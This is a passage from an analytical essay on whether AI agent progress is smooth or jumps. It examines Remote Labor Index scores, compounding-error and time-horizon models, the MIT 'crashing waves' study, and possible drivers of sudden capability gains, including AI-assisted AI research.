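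The table compares four simple curves. All of its figures are calculated, assuming eight months between the first two scores (from the end of October to the start of July) and four and a third months from then until 10 November.

| Curve | What stays constant | Prediction for November | How early 41.3% came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.7 percentage points gained a month | 23% | 11 months |
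| Proportional fall in failures | 1.8% of remaining failures removed a month | 22% | 15 months |
| Straight line in log-odds | 0.25 gained a month | 36% | 1 month |
| Constant doubling time | Score doubles every 3 months | 43% | On time |

For example, the log-odds of success rose from −3.66 to −1.67 in the first eight months, or 0.249 a month. Another four and a third months at that rate would add 1.08, bringing the log-odds to −0.59, a success rate of 36%.

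The same score is a jump of about a year on the first two curves and close to trend on the other two. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the Center for AI Safety describes the RLI score as doubling every three months, which is the curve in the bottom row. November's result would have been far higher than expected for someone who predicted a steady number of extra projects each month, but slightly lower than expected for someone who predicted steady doubling.

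The straight line was already a poor choice before November. It reaches 4.17% about a month after the starting date, but no agent reached that score until Claude Opus 4.6 did in 2026. Progress in percentage points had therefore been speeding up for a while. The score would also rise slowly at first under almost any model of improving agents, because it began close to zero.

The other two curves fit better, but the test is only weak evidence for them. The first score is based on only six projects, and its margin of error runs from about 1% to 5%. Across that range, the log-odds line predicts between 27% and 48% for November, and the doubling curve predicts between 29% and 70%. The two predictions would also fall to 28% and 31% if the July score belonged at the end of the month instead of the beginning.

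The stronger setup used in July also distorts the test. Besides using better scaffolds and larger budgets, the Center for AI Safety had added a second agent that criticized each piece of work as a demanding client would. The first agent revised the work until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out, and these revisions improved the results. The curves wrongly include this one-time gain in a trend that is expected to continue.

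Correcting for this would make November's score more surprising. Suppose the new setup would have raised the first score from 2.5% to 5%. The log-odds line would then predict 27% for November and the doubling curve 29%, so the actual score would have arrived about four months ahead of the line and two months ahead of the curve. The 5% is only a guess, but any upward correction to the first score makes a jump more likely.

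The scores of individual models also suggest a small jump. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched on 22 September, completed 21.3% of the projects. Without Fable 5.2, the best score in November would have been slightly below all four predictions. Fable 5.2 scored 0.96 higher than Opus 5.5 in log-odds, a gain that would have taken nearly four months at the earlier rate but took seven weeks at most. Curves drawn through scores several months apart can easily hide a step like this.

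The step was also narrow. Fable 5.2 only just beat Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, by 67.6% to 66.4%, and it did worse on ProgramBench, at 85.6% to 91.2%, according to thezvi. Its lead was much larger on a set of scientific tasks, at 74.6% to 58.7%. A general jump in capability should have produced larger gains on more of these tests.

### Smooth trends or thresholds?

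People who see smooth progress put most weight on broad indices. Wiblin says that if he had to look at one number, he would choose the ECI. He observes that throughout the index's record since 2022, people kept predicting that AI progress was about to stall, and it never did. He finds it surprising that everyone was so surprised by December 2025, since in his view more data and computing power had improved the models much as before.

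However, an index such as the ECI tends to look smooth even when some of its parts don't, because it combines dozens of benchmarks and a leap on one barely moves the total. Tracking only the best model from any company also hides jumps by companies that were behind. Mythos was well above Anthropic's own trend, but the public frontier stayed close to a straight line through September.

The scale is also open to question. Epoch AI designed the ECI so that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability* objects that capability has no natural unit, and that the spacing of ECI scores, like that of IQ scores, comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. A small gain in a benchmark score could be a large gain in capability, or the reverse. The ECI can still help with noticing changes of pace, but its straight line is weaker evidence of steady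 progress than a straight line in the speed of aircraft would be. Epoch AI also cautions that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index.

Users tend to notice whether an agent can do a particular job. thezvi finds Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes but calls it a "bazooka" for difficult, complex or long tasks. One Useful Thing describes using Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, a project for which the writer knew of no published instructions. The agent worked out how to control the lights, knob and joystick by reading the code of two existing apps, and it wrote six playable games on the first try. A model that completed only most of the work would have been of little use to the person who wanted the games.

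Such accounts are hard to generalize from because every user has a different threshold. In Hong's test, the same model still fell short of the standard for an employee, so anyone waiting for an agent that could take over a research job would have noticed no step in November. Enthusiasts are also more likely to write about a task that suddenly worked than about tasks that had worked for months.

Anthropic's internal figures are better evidence for thresholds, because they track success on one kind of work over time. Claude's success rate on hard, open-ended programming tasks rose from about 10% to 75% in nine months, and Wiblin infers from the data that most of the increase probably came from the switch to Mythos. Yet Mythos reached its score on Anthropic's capability index only three months earlier than expected.

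## How can steady improvement cause a sudden change in what agents finish?

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail, so a modest drop in its error rate can greatly increase the number of tasks it finishes. This could explain why Claude's success rate on hard programming tasks rose sharply when its measured capability was only slightly ahead of trend.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake on any one of them ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 0.98¹⁰⁰ of such tasks, or 13%. In this table, each row halves the error rate of the row above:

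| Errors per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 43% | 0.02% | about 0 |
| 4% | 66% | 1.7% | about 0 |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | about 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | about 0 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.25% | 98% | 78% | 8% |

The agent improves by the same proportion each time. But a client with 100-step jobs would see almost no change at first, and then see the share of jobs finished climb from 2% to 61% over three rows. A client with 10-step jobs would have noticed the improvement much earlier, and a client with 1,000-step jobs would not have noticed it yet.

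Halving the error rate also doubles the number of steps an agent can complete at a given success rate. If longer tasks differ only in having more steps, and time horizons double every four months, each row of the table takes about four months. Cutting the error rate to an eighth takes three halvings, or a year, and raises a success rate of 10% to 75% (because 0.75⁸ = 0.10). Anthropic's models improved that much in nine months, with Mythos arriving three months earlier than this calculation predicts. The close match is partly luck, since nobody has shown that those programming tasks behave like chains of equal steps. Still, a gain of 65 percentage points doesn't require an equally dramatic gain in capability.

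Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a general formula. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps *H* that it can complete with probability *s* is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. An agent with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing 693. The second agent would score only 0.9 percentage points higher on a test of single steps, so short tests can make progress appear to be slowing while the length of task that agents can finish is still growing quickly.

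Sinha and colleagues also tested how well AI models carry out a long task when they don't need to plan or know anything. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns.

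Reasoning models did far better when Sinha and colleagues put many steps into a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were equally likely at every step, GPT-5's error rate would be about 0.010% per step and Claude's 0.052%, so a difference of about 0.04 percentage points would let GPT-5 complete five times as many steps.

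### What changes when agents can fix their mistakes?

In the table, every mistake is fatal, but agents can often undo a mistake. A programmer who introduces a bug, sees a test fail and fixes the code has lost only some time.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 2% of steps but catches and repairs a share *r* of them. The rate of fatal errors is then 2% × (1 − r). If the agent repairs none of its mistakes, it finishes 13% of 100-step tasks. If it repairs 80%, it finishes 67%, and if it repairs 90%, it finishes 82%. It could therefore go from failing most tasks to completing most of them without making fewer mistakes.

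An agent can only recover from mistakes that it notices and can reverse. It can't recall an email it has sent to the wrong client, for example. Agents on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) often missed visible faults in their own designs, so coding agents' gains in debugging may not carry over to design work.

A mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. To test this, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured the model's accuracy on the 100th turn. Very large models without reasoning were almost perfect when the record was correct, but became less accurate as the share of wrong answers increased. The researchers think this is because these models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, which after many errors is to make another.

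Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They worked out each new turn without referring to their old answers. The spread of reasoning models since late 2024 may therefore have removed one cause of failure on long tasks, as well as making each step more accurate.

In this experiment, though, a model that got the total wrong and later corrected it still failed the task. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out this kind of recovery. Their results show how errors build up, but probably understate how far an agent can get on work where it can fix its mistakes.

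### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of compounding errors to METR's time horizons. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls with task length in the same way that a radioactive material decays, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life:

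success rate = 0.5^(task length / half-life)

An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling a task's length squares the agent's chance of success.

The model predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. When Ord proposed the model, the best agent in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio was 0.25, which was close enough to the prediction given the uncertainty in both estimates.

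Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant failure rate much worse. With a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, it should have had an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09 instead of 0.32. Estimates for a single agent are noisy, but this agent was less reliable on short tasks and better at very long ones than a constant failure rate would imply.

Human professionals don't fit the model either. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would reduce that to 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the results mixed people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

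In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A more flexible curve, called a Weibull, had fitted METR's data better:

success rate = exp(−(task length / λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale and *k* sets how the risk of failure changes during the task. When *k* is 1, the risk is constant and the curve matches the half-life model. When *k* is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. The value of *k* was around 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for people. With *k* at 0.6, the 80% horizon should be 0.15 times the 50% horizon, or about 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. This is closer to the measured 27 minutes, though still too high.

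The choice of curve matters most for jobs that require high reliability. Ord points out that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although the two fit the available data about equally well. A business that needs 99% reliability therefore can't use the 50% horizon to work out when an agent will be good enough.

### Does the risk really fall during a task?

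*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that Ord's second conclusion doesn't follow from the data. METR tests agents on many different tasks, and some are much harder than others of the same length. Even if the risk of failure is constant within each task, the combined curve can look as though the risk is falling.

If half of all tasks were easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half were hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, an agent would complete 84% of the easy one-hour tasks and 6% of the hard ones, for an average of 45%. On two-hour tasks, it would complete 71% of the easy ones and 0.4% of the hard ones, for an average of 36%. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, doubling the length would square the 45% and leave only 20%. The average falls more slowly here because nearly all of the successes come from easy tasks.

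Zhao uses repeated attempts at the same task to separate the two explanations. If an agent nearly always gets the same result, much of the variation must come from differences between tasks. After accounting for these differences, Zhao finds no evidence in METR's data that the risk falls during a task. For the five strongest models in an older set of results, the risk seems to rise, as it would if mistakes led to more mistakes.

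But that result is fragile. In the newer data, it disappears for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao keeps only the tasks that METR timed people on. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on longer, which METR's data can't confirm. Difficulty might grow faster than the time people need. Researchers would have to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task to settle this.

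*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) provides useful evidence about sudden changes by measuring how often an agent's repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail. This happened 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if task length alone determined the chance of success.

Agents tend to either succeed at a particular task almost every time or fail almost every time. Someone who gives an agent the same job every week may see it fail for a year and then suddenly start to succeed, even while its average success rate across many jobs rises slowly.

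### Does pass/fail scoring create the jump?

AI researchers debated sudden gains before agents were in common use. In *Emergent abilities of large language models* (2022), Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities appear abruptly as models get larger and are hard to predict from smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric can create these jumps.

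Suppose a test asks for a sum with a five-digit answer and gives no credit unless every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time, independently, scores 3%. One with 70% accuracy per digit scores 17%, and one with 90% accuracy scores 59%. If the test gave a mark for each digit instead, the same models would score 50%, 70% and 90%, with no jump.

Both scoring rules are valid. Someone who needs the correct total can't use an answer with only four correct digits, so the late surge is real for them. But they could have seen it coming by giving partial marks. In practice, whether people can anticipate such a surge depends on whether a smooth measure exists and whether anyone is tracking it.

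A more recent experiment by Sinha and colleagues supports parts of both positions. Small differences in accuracy per step led to very large differences in the length of task that models could finish, as we would expect from Schaeffer and colleagues' argument. But finishing the longer tasks was still a real ability that the weaker models lacked.

Good smooth measures are harder to find for messier work. Detailed marking schemes didn't work for the RLI. Its Elo scores showed that agents were improving in 2025, but not how much more they had to improve before clients would accept their work.

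### Crashing waves and rising tides

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, 2026) tests for sudden change across a much wider range of work and contrasts two patterns. In a "crashing wave", success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so a small improvement takes AI from almost always failing at tasks of a certain length to almost always completing them. In a "rising tide", success depends only weakly on length, and improvement raises it a little for tasks of every length.

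The researchers started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks people do in each occupation. They used an AI model to write short, self-contained examples of these tasks and gave the examples to 41 AI models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The July 2026 version of the study covers 12,078 examples from 6,648 tasks. Half of the examples would take a person less than 2 hours 45 minutes.

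People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers without being told that AI had written them. A 7 out of 9 meant a manager would accept the answer as minimally sufficient without edits, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. Across all models, 60% of the 60,845 ratings were at least 7, about 50% were at least 8, and 27% were 9.

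Mertens and colleagues then estimated how success changes with the time a person would need:

log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(task length)

The slope, β, was −0.27, so success rates fell very gently as tasks got longer. When a task takes ten times as long, the log-odds of success fall by 0.27, which lowers a 60% success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. In about half of the 22 groups of occupations, the researchers couldn't distinguish the slope from zero.

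With newer models, success rates rose by about the same amount at every task length, 8 to 10 percentage points a year, which is fast enough to halve the failure rate every 2.2 to 2.8 years. On tasks of an hour and a half, for example, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

In the MIT study, larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, and their advantage shrank as tasks got longer. Sinha and colleagues found almost the opposite on their chains of additions, where larger models stayed accurate for many more turns. This suggests that the long tasks in the MIT study weren't chains in which one error ruins the result.

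### How much difference does the slope make?

METR's data have a much steeper slope, which we can estimate from Opus 4.5's two horizons. Its success rate falls from 80% on tasks of 27 minutes to 50% on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, a drop of 1.39 in log-odds. The longer tasks are 10.7 times as long, so we divide by log₁₀(10.7), which is 1.03, and get a slope of −1.35. When Mertens and colleagues applied their own method to METR's data for many models, they got −1.08. Removing the shortest tasks changed this only to −0.99.

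The table compares what these slopes would mean for a group of tasks of the same length. The figures are calculated, not measured. The last column assumes that horizons double every four months, or every 2.7 months for the MIT study, as Mertens and colleagues estimate.

| Model of success | Slope | One doubling of the horizon raises 50% to | Time to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant half-life | Varies | 71% | 1.5 years |
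| METR, Opus 4.5 | −1.35 | 60% | 3.6 years |
| METR, many models | −1.08 | 58% | 4.5 years |
| MIT study | −0.27 | 52% | 12 years |

A constant failure rate that simply compounds would produce something like a wave, but even then the rise would take a year and a half. With METR's slope, it would take about four years. METR's data are therefore much closer to a crashing wave than the MIT data are, but they don't imply that agents will go from useless to reliable on a whole class of tasks within a few months.

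The table also shows why it is risky to compare doubling times from different tests. The MIT study's horizons double faster than METR's, yet its success rates rise more slowly. On a nearly flat curve, a tiny rise in the success rate moves the 50% point to much longer tasks. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

METR's slope isn't the same at every task length. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming a straight-line relationship between task length and difficulty. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose more steadily at other lengths.

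As a result, a jump in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes requires much less improvement than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. If a model's ability increased steadily, its time horizon would rise quickly through the first range, and then progress would appear to slow. But when Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability directly, the result looked almost identical to METR's original chart. The flat patch makes some jumps misleading, but it doesn't overturn the long-run trend.

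Nobody knows whether tasks that take people days or weeks include similar patches. If they do, the horizon could jump without any unusual gain in ability.

### Can we trust the MIT study's flat slope?

The MIT study's most important limitation is that it didn't test agents. Each model received a description of about 150 words that contained everything it needed, and it replied once in no more than 700 words. It didn't have to open files, use software or ask anyone a question. Mertens and colleagues point out that 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the limit rarely constrained the models. But an agent that must build a working product over several hours has far more opportunities to make a fatal mistake than a model that writes a page of text.

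This may also explain why METR's slope is steeper. METR's tasks are scored automatically, so one bug can turn a nearly correct program into a failure, while a human reader can overlook a small flaw in a memo. The subject matter probably isn't the reason, because the MIT study's computing and mathematics tasks have a slope of −0.29, almost the same as its other tasks.

The tasks had also passed through two filters that favoured AI. GPT-4 removed any task if it estimated that AI would save less than 10% of a worker's time, which left 63% of the O*NET list. GPT-5 then checked that a language model could complete each example in text. The 60% success rate therefore doesn't apply to work in general. The filters could also have flattened the slope, if they removed more of the difficult long tasks than of the difficult short ones.

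"Minimally sufficient" is a low standard, and the raters had to guess what a manager would accept. Someone reading a well-written answer may also not check every fact. However, the low standard doesn't seem to cause the flat slope. Counting only answers better than an average worker's lowered the success rate to 27% but made the slope slightly flatter, at −0.21.

The raters also estimated how long each task would take, and errors in those estimates would make the slope look flatter than it is. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to hide a slope as steep as METR's. For example, a two-hour task would have to be estimated at 11 hours or 22 minutes. Typical errors that large seem unlikely, though smaller ones may have flattened the slope somewhat.

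Finally, the newest models in the study came out in August 2025, before Opus 4.5 changed many programmers' minds and before the large gains on the RLI. The study is good evidence that AI models improved gradually at short written tasks up to that point, but it doesn't show whether agents have improved gradually since then.

### Sudden gains when length doesn't matter

When the Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long they had taken the professional, each model's pass rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The Center concluded that time horizons don't work as a measure of progress on the RLI. These results date from July, when the best agent had passed only 38 projects, so a mild decline could have gone unnoticed, but one as steep as METR's would have been much harder to miss.

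By Mertens and colleagues' reasoning, a flat slope should mean gradual improvement, or a "rising tide". But the RLI's best score then rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in about four months, a gain of 1.32 in log-odds. In the MIT study, each doubling adds 0.081 and there are 4.4 doublings in a year, so the rate of progress is about 0.36 a year. At that rate, the RLI's gain would have taken more than three and a half years.

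The mathematical model behind the MIT study helps explain how both results are possible. In that model, the slope depends on how quickly the number of critical steps grows with task length, and on how much success depends on everything else. If success depends on many unrelated things, the slope is flat and progress is gradual, because each improvement in AI helps with only a few more tasks. But the slope is also flat if long tasks don't have more critical steps than short ones. In that case, we can't infer from the slope how quickly success rates will rise.

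The second explanation seems to fit the RLI better. A floor plan may take an architect many hours because drawing is slow, while an agent can produce the lines in minutes with a program. The client's acceptance may depend on one thing, such as whether the agent notices that a door opens into a wall. If many projects have the same obstacle, an agent that overcomes it could start passing both short and long projects at about the same time. Knowing why agents fail each project would be more useful for anticipating such a jump than knowing how long the project takes a person.

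## What could make capability itself jump or speed up?

Thresholds can explain a sudden gain in finished work, but capability itself also sometimes rises above its trend, as it did for a few months with Claude Mythos. Five things could cause this again before 2029: a much larger base model, a new training method, more computing power per task, better scaffolds, and AI that does AI research.

To judge the size of a jump, it helps to know what ordinary progress consists of. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, AI companies use about four times as much computing power for training each year, and better algorithms make it go about three times as far. Multiplying the two gives a twelvefold annual rise in "effective compute". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use Epoch AI's data to relate effective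 compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

gain in ECI points = 6.5 × ln(growth in effective compute)

A twelvefold rise in effective compute therefore adds about 16 points, close to the 14 points a year that the index has gained since September 2024. The inputs are rough, so the match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points, or four months of progress at the recent rate.

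### A much larger base model

AI companies first pretrain a base model. The model predicts missing words in an enormous amount of text, and training adjusts its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its answers) to make the predictions more accurate. A model with more parameters can learn subtler patterns. But companies generally train a much bigger model from scratch, so this kind of progress comes in steps.

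Wiblin expects each leading company to do this every year or two, as it obtains enough chips and memory. Growth in computing power implies a similar interval. If computing power grows fourfold a year, a company could do a training run five times larger after 14 months (ln 5 / ln 4 = 1.16 years), or after 18 months if it grows threefold. Between these runs, companies improve their existing base model with other kinds of training.

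Mythos is the clearest recent example, but its size is unconfirmed. Wiblin says the "word on the street" is that it is perhaps five times as large as the previous Opus models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, infers the same ratio from the price, which was about five times higher. But price is a poor guide to size. thezvi notes that Fable 5.2 is considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1 despite being more capable. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos jump, cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier above Opus, which supports the idea that it is larger but not that it is five times as large.

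The jump doesn't require such a large increase. Mythos came about three months ahead of Anthropic's trend, which is 3.5 points if Anthropic's internal index behaves like Epoch's. By the formula above, a model would be 3.5 points ahead if it had 1.7 times the effective compute that the trend predicted for its date. A fivefold increase would be worth about 10 points, or nine months of progress, but much of that gain would have been on trend, since companies expect to use far more computing power with each new base model.

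Todd also considers other explanations. The score could be a fluke, Anthropic could have been catching up after lagging on the public index, or the model may have learned general planning skills that will keep its progress on long tasks accelerating. He finds a fluke or an unusually large training run most plausible.

A repeat before 2029 is very likely. 80,000 Hours expects the computing power available for training to at least triple each year until 2028, so each leading company should have time for one or two more large runs. It also reports that pretraining has grown more slowly recently because companies found better uses for some of the money, not because larger models stopped improving.

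But these jumps may do little to bring AGI closer. The trend of 14 points a year already includes the gains from larger base models, so forecasters who add a bonus for each new one would count the same progress twice. A company that does its next big training run early gets the gain sooner, but then has to wait longer before it can afford another.

### A new training method

The reasoning models that appeared in September 2024 came from a different kind of training. Developers give a model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths puzzle. The model writes out its reasoning, and if the answer is correct, the training process makes it more likely to reason that way again. Researchers call the feedback from these automatic checks verifiable rewards.

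According to 80,000 Hours, this didn't seem to work before 2023 because the models made too many mistakes in each chain of reasoning. A model that never gets near the right answer has no successes to learn from. Once base models could occasionally succeed, developers could build on those successes, and the models improved quickly.

In 2023, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written to be hard for non-experts. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, scored 70%, about the same as people with PhDs in the relevant fields. Three months after o1, OpenAI announced o3 and claimed it solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, almost none of which o1 had solved.

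The effect lasted because companies had been spending so little on this kind of training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used only about $1 million of computing power on it for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. A large company could increase a budget that small a thousandfold by moving resources from elsewhere. If the budget grew only as fast as total training compute, which quadruples each year, the same increase would take five years.

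That opportunity has mostly gone. An 80,000 Hours article reports that reinforcement learning (training by reward) now uses most training compute, so from here it can't grow much faster than the total compute used for training. This might slow progress, but the public ECI scores don't show a slowdown yet. Past guesses about the remaining room for improvement have also been too low. In August 2025, the article's author predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026, the best models had nearly exhausted even the hardest set of problems.

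80,000 Hours counts a new driver of AI progress every one or two years, and a more fundamental advance, such as deep learning, about once a decade. If such advances arrived at random at those rates, the chance of at least one new driver in the next two years would be 63% to 86%, and the chance of a fundamental advance would be 18%. These percentages are only as reliable as the count. Drivers are easier to recognize in hindsight, and the list includes better scaffolds and longer thinking as well as new training methods. Of the drivers listed, only reasoning training coincides with a clear change in the ECI's growth rate.

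Continual learning is the most discussed candidate. A current model's parameters stop changing when its training ends. An agent can keep notes and reread them, but it doesn't get better at a job over months of practice, as an employee does. 80,000 Hours lists this limitation among the likely reasons agents struggle with long projects that require a lot of background knowledge. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that AI won't be able to learn most jobs without continual learning.

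Continual learning showed little sign of a breakthrough by late 2026. Wiblin could see no progress on it before coding agents became so useful in December 2025, and in October 2026, 80,000 Hours still described it as a weakness that researchers were trying to fix. People learn messy jobs with at most a few decades of experience, so AI should in principle be able to do the same, but we can't tell from this when it might.

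The December change also makes continual learning look less essential than some people had thought, at least for programming. 80,000 Hours suggests that larger base models and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can consider at once) might be enough for other work too. Continual learning would probably help more with actual jobs than with benchmark scores, because most benchmark tasks are too short and self-contained for experience to matter.

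### More inference compute

A model can also do better without further training if it uses more computing power on each task. It can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and choose the most common answer. When OpenAI let o1 reason for up to 100 times longer than usual, its accuracy on coding problems kept rising. OpenAI later claimed a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, and said its models had produced over 100 billion tokens (roughly 77 billion words) in the process.

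In January 2026, Wiblin argued that more than half of the previous year's gains in capability might have come from longer thinking. If so, agents would soon cost more than the people they replaced. He has since partly retracted this because of an analysis of METR's tasks by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood found that the cost of a successful attempt had stayed at about 3% of what a person would be paid, even as agents took on much longer tasks. Agents produce hundreds or thousands of times more reasoning than they did several years ago, but mostly because people give them bigger jobs, which would also take a human longer.

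The 3% figure leaves room for a jump, because a company could spend about 30 times as much on an agent (1/0.03 ≈ 33) and still pay no more than it would for a person. It could do this only once, since any further increase would make the agent more expensive than the person. After the jump, progress would continue from the new level at the old rate.

The returns also fall as spending rises. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that letting a model think for 100,000 times longer could be worth as much as 1,000 times more training compute, according to 80,000 Hours. If the same relationship holds for smaller increases, thinking for 30 times longer is worth 30^0.6, or 7.7, times more training compute. That would add 13 points to the ECI, almost a year of progress. But the estimate predates reasoning models, which may already get some of this benefit in normal use.

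METR's tasks suggest a slightly smaller gain from repeated attempts. By METR's rule of thumb, an agent with a 50% success rate is inconsistent on about a third of the tasks and never completes another third. If someone could tell which attempts had worked, unlimited attempts could add the inconsistent third to the agent's successes, raising its success rate to 67% at most. Using the slopes estimated from METR's data, that increase is equivalent to 1.7 to 2.1 doublings of the time horizon, or seven to nine months of progress.

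Other kinds of work have less room for such a jump. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), Fable 5's spending limit was already a large part of the median project's price, which leaves little room for a thirtyfold increase. Companies are also already using some of the available room by spending more. thezvi attributes Fable 5.2's improvement on the AutomationBench test, from 42.5% to 51.4%, essentially to higher spending.

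Wiblin thinks AI companies are the most likely to pay for much longer thinking, because their own researchers are so expensive. So we should expect this jump to come first in AI research and a few other valuable fields, while most customers keep buying the cheaper version.

### Better scaffolds

The same model can achieve more with better tools and better ways to check its work. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety ran the RLI's agents in their makers' own programming scaffolds and added a tool for operating a graphical desktop. An agent takes a screenshot, clicks or types, then takes another screenshot to check the result. The tool let the agents use more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D models and Audacity for sound.

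The Center reports that adding a second agent as a critic also improved results, but doesn't say by how much. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 4.17% of projects in an older scaffold, and Opus 4.8 completed 8.33% in the new one, so the whole new setup at most roughly doubled the score, even if Opus 4.8 was no better as a model. Fable 5 then scored 15.8% in essentially the same setup, so most of that gain must have come from the model. Fable 5's larger budget was meant to cover its higher prices, though it may also have helped a little. These ratios are imprecise because the two lower scores are based on only 10 and 20 successes.

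Testing both models in both scaffolds would give a better answer, but human evaluation makes that expensive. The scaffold's effect may also depend on the model. A critic that can't spot a misshapen 3D object can't help an agent fix it, so the same scaffold could be almost useless with a weak model and very helpful with a stronger one.

Testers have run the same model in two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, which makes for a cleaner comparison. thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard scaffold and 97.7% in one that used its provider's features, so the share it missed fell from 21% to 2.3%. The scaffold can also change which model is ahead. Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard scaffold, but GPT-6 Astra beats it with 98.6% when both use their providers' features.

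Developers can improve scaffolds at any time, without waiting for a new training run. The next gains may come from large teams of agents, which companies have recently begun training to cooperate. thezvi reports that a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it in a form that a computer can check line by line.

Most paid work is much harder to divide into a thousand pieces that a computer can check. A scaffold also can't provide an ability that the model lacks entirely. Scaffolds are therefore likely to produce further jumps on particular kinds of tasks, but less likely to produce a jump across most remote work.

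### How much of AI research can AI do?

People still direct the search for better algorithms and training methods. If AI takes over more of that search, each improvement could help produce the next, which would speed up progress as well as raise capability.

Anthropic tracks this with an index of its own research and engineering work. Epoch AI developed the index's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", doing most of the task from a short request while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By then, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

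Anthropic based these ratings on internal documents and Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The index is a prototype that outsiders can't easily check. Even a perfect index wouldn't measure how much faster research goes. If the tasks Claude leads had once taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, researchers could do 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. The true figure could be lower, because supervision takes time, or higher, because Claude also speeds up tasks it doesn't lead.

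AI has improved faster at some parts of research than at others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score 15 months later.

AI models have been less impressive at choosing what to study. Anthropic looked at cases where its researchers believed they had taken a wrong turn, and found that Mythos would have suggested a better direction 64% of the time. Wiblin points out that this is an easy test, since it includes only the humans' mistakes. Where the researchers thought they had chosen well, the AI had a better idea only 20% of the time. The judges were also AI models, and they knew how the work had turned out.

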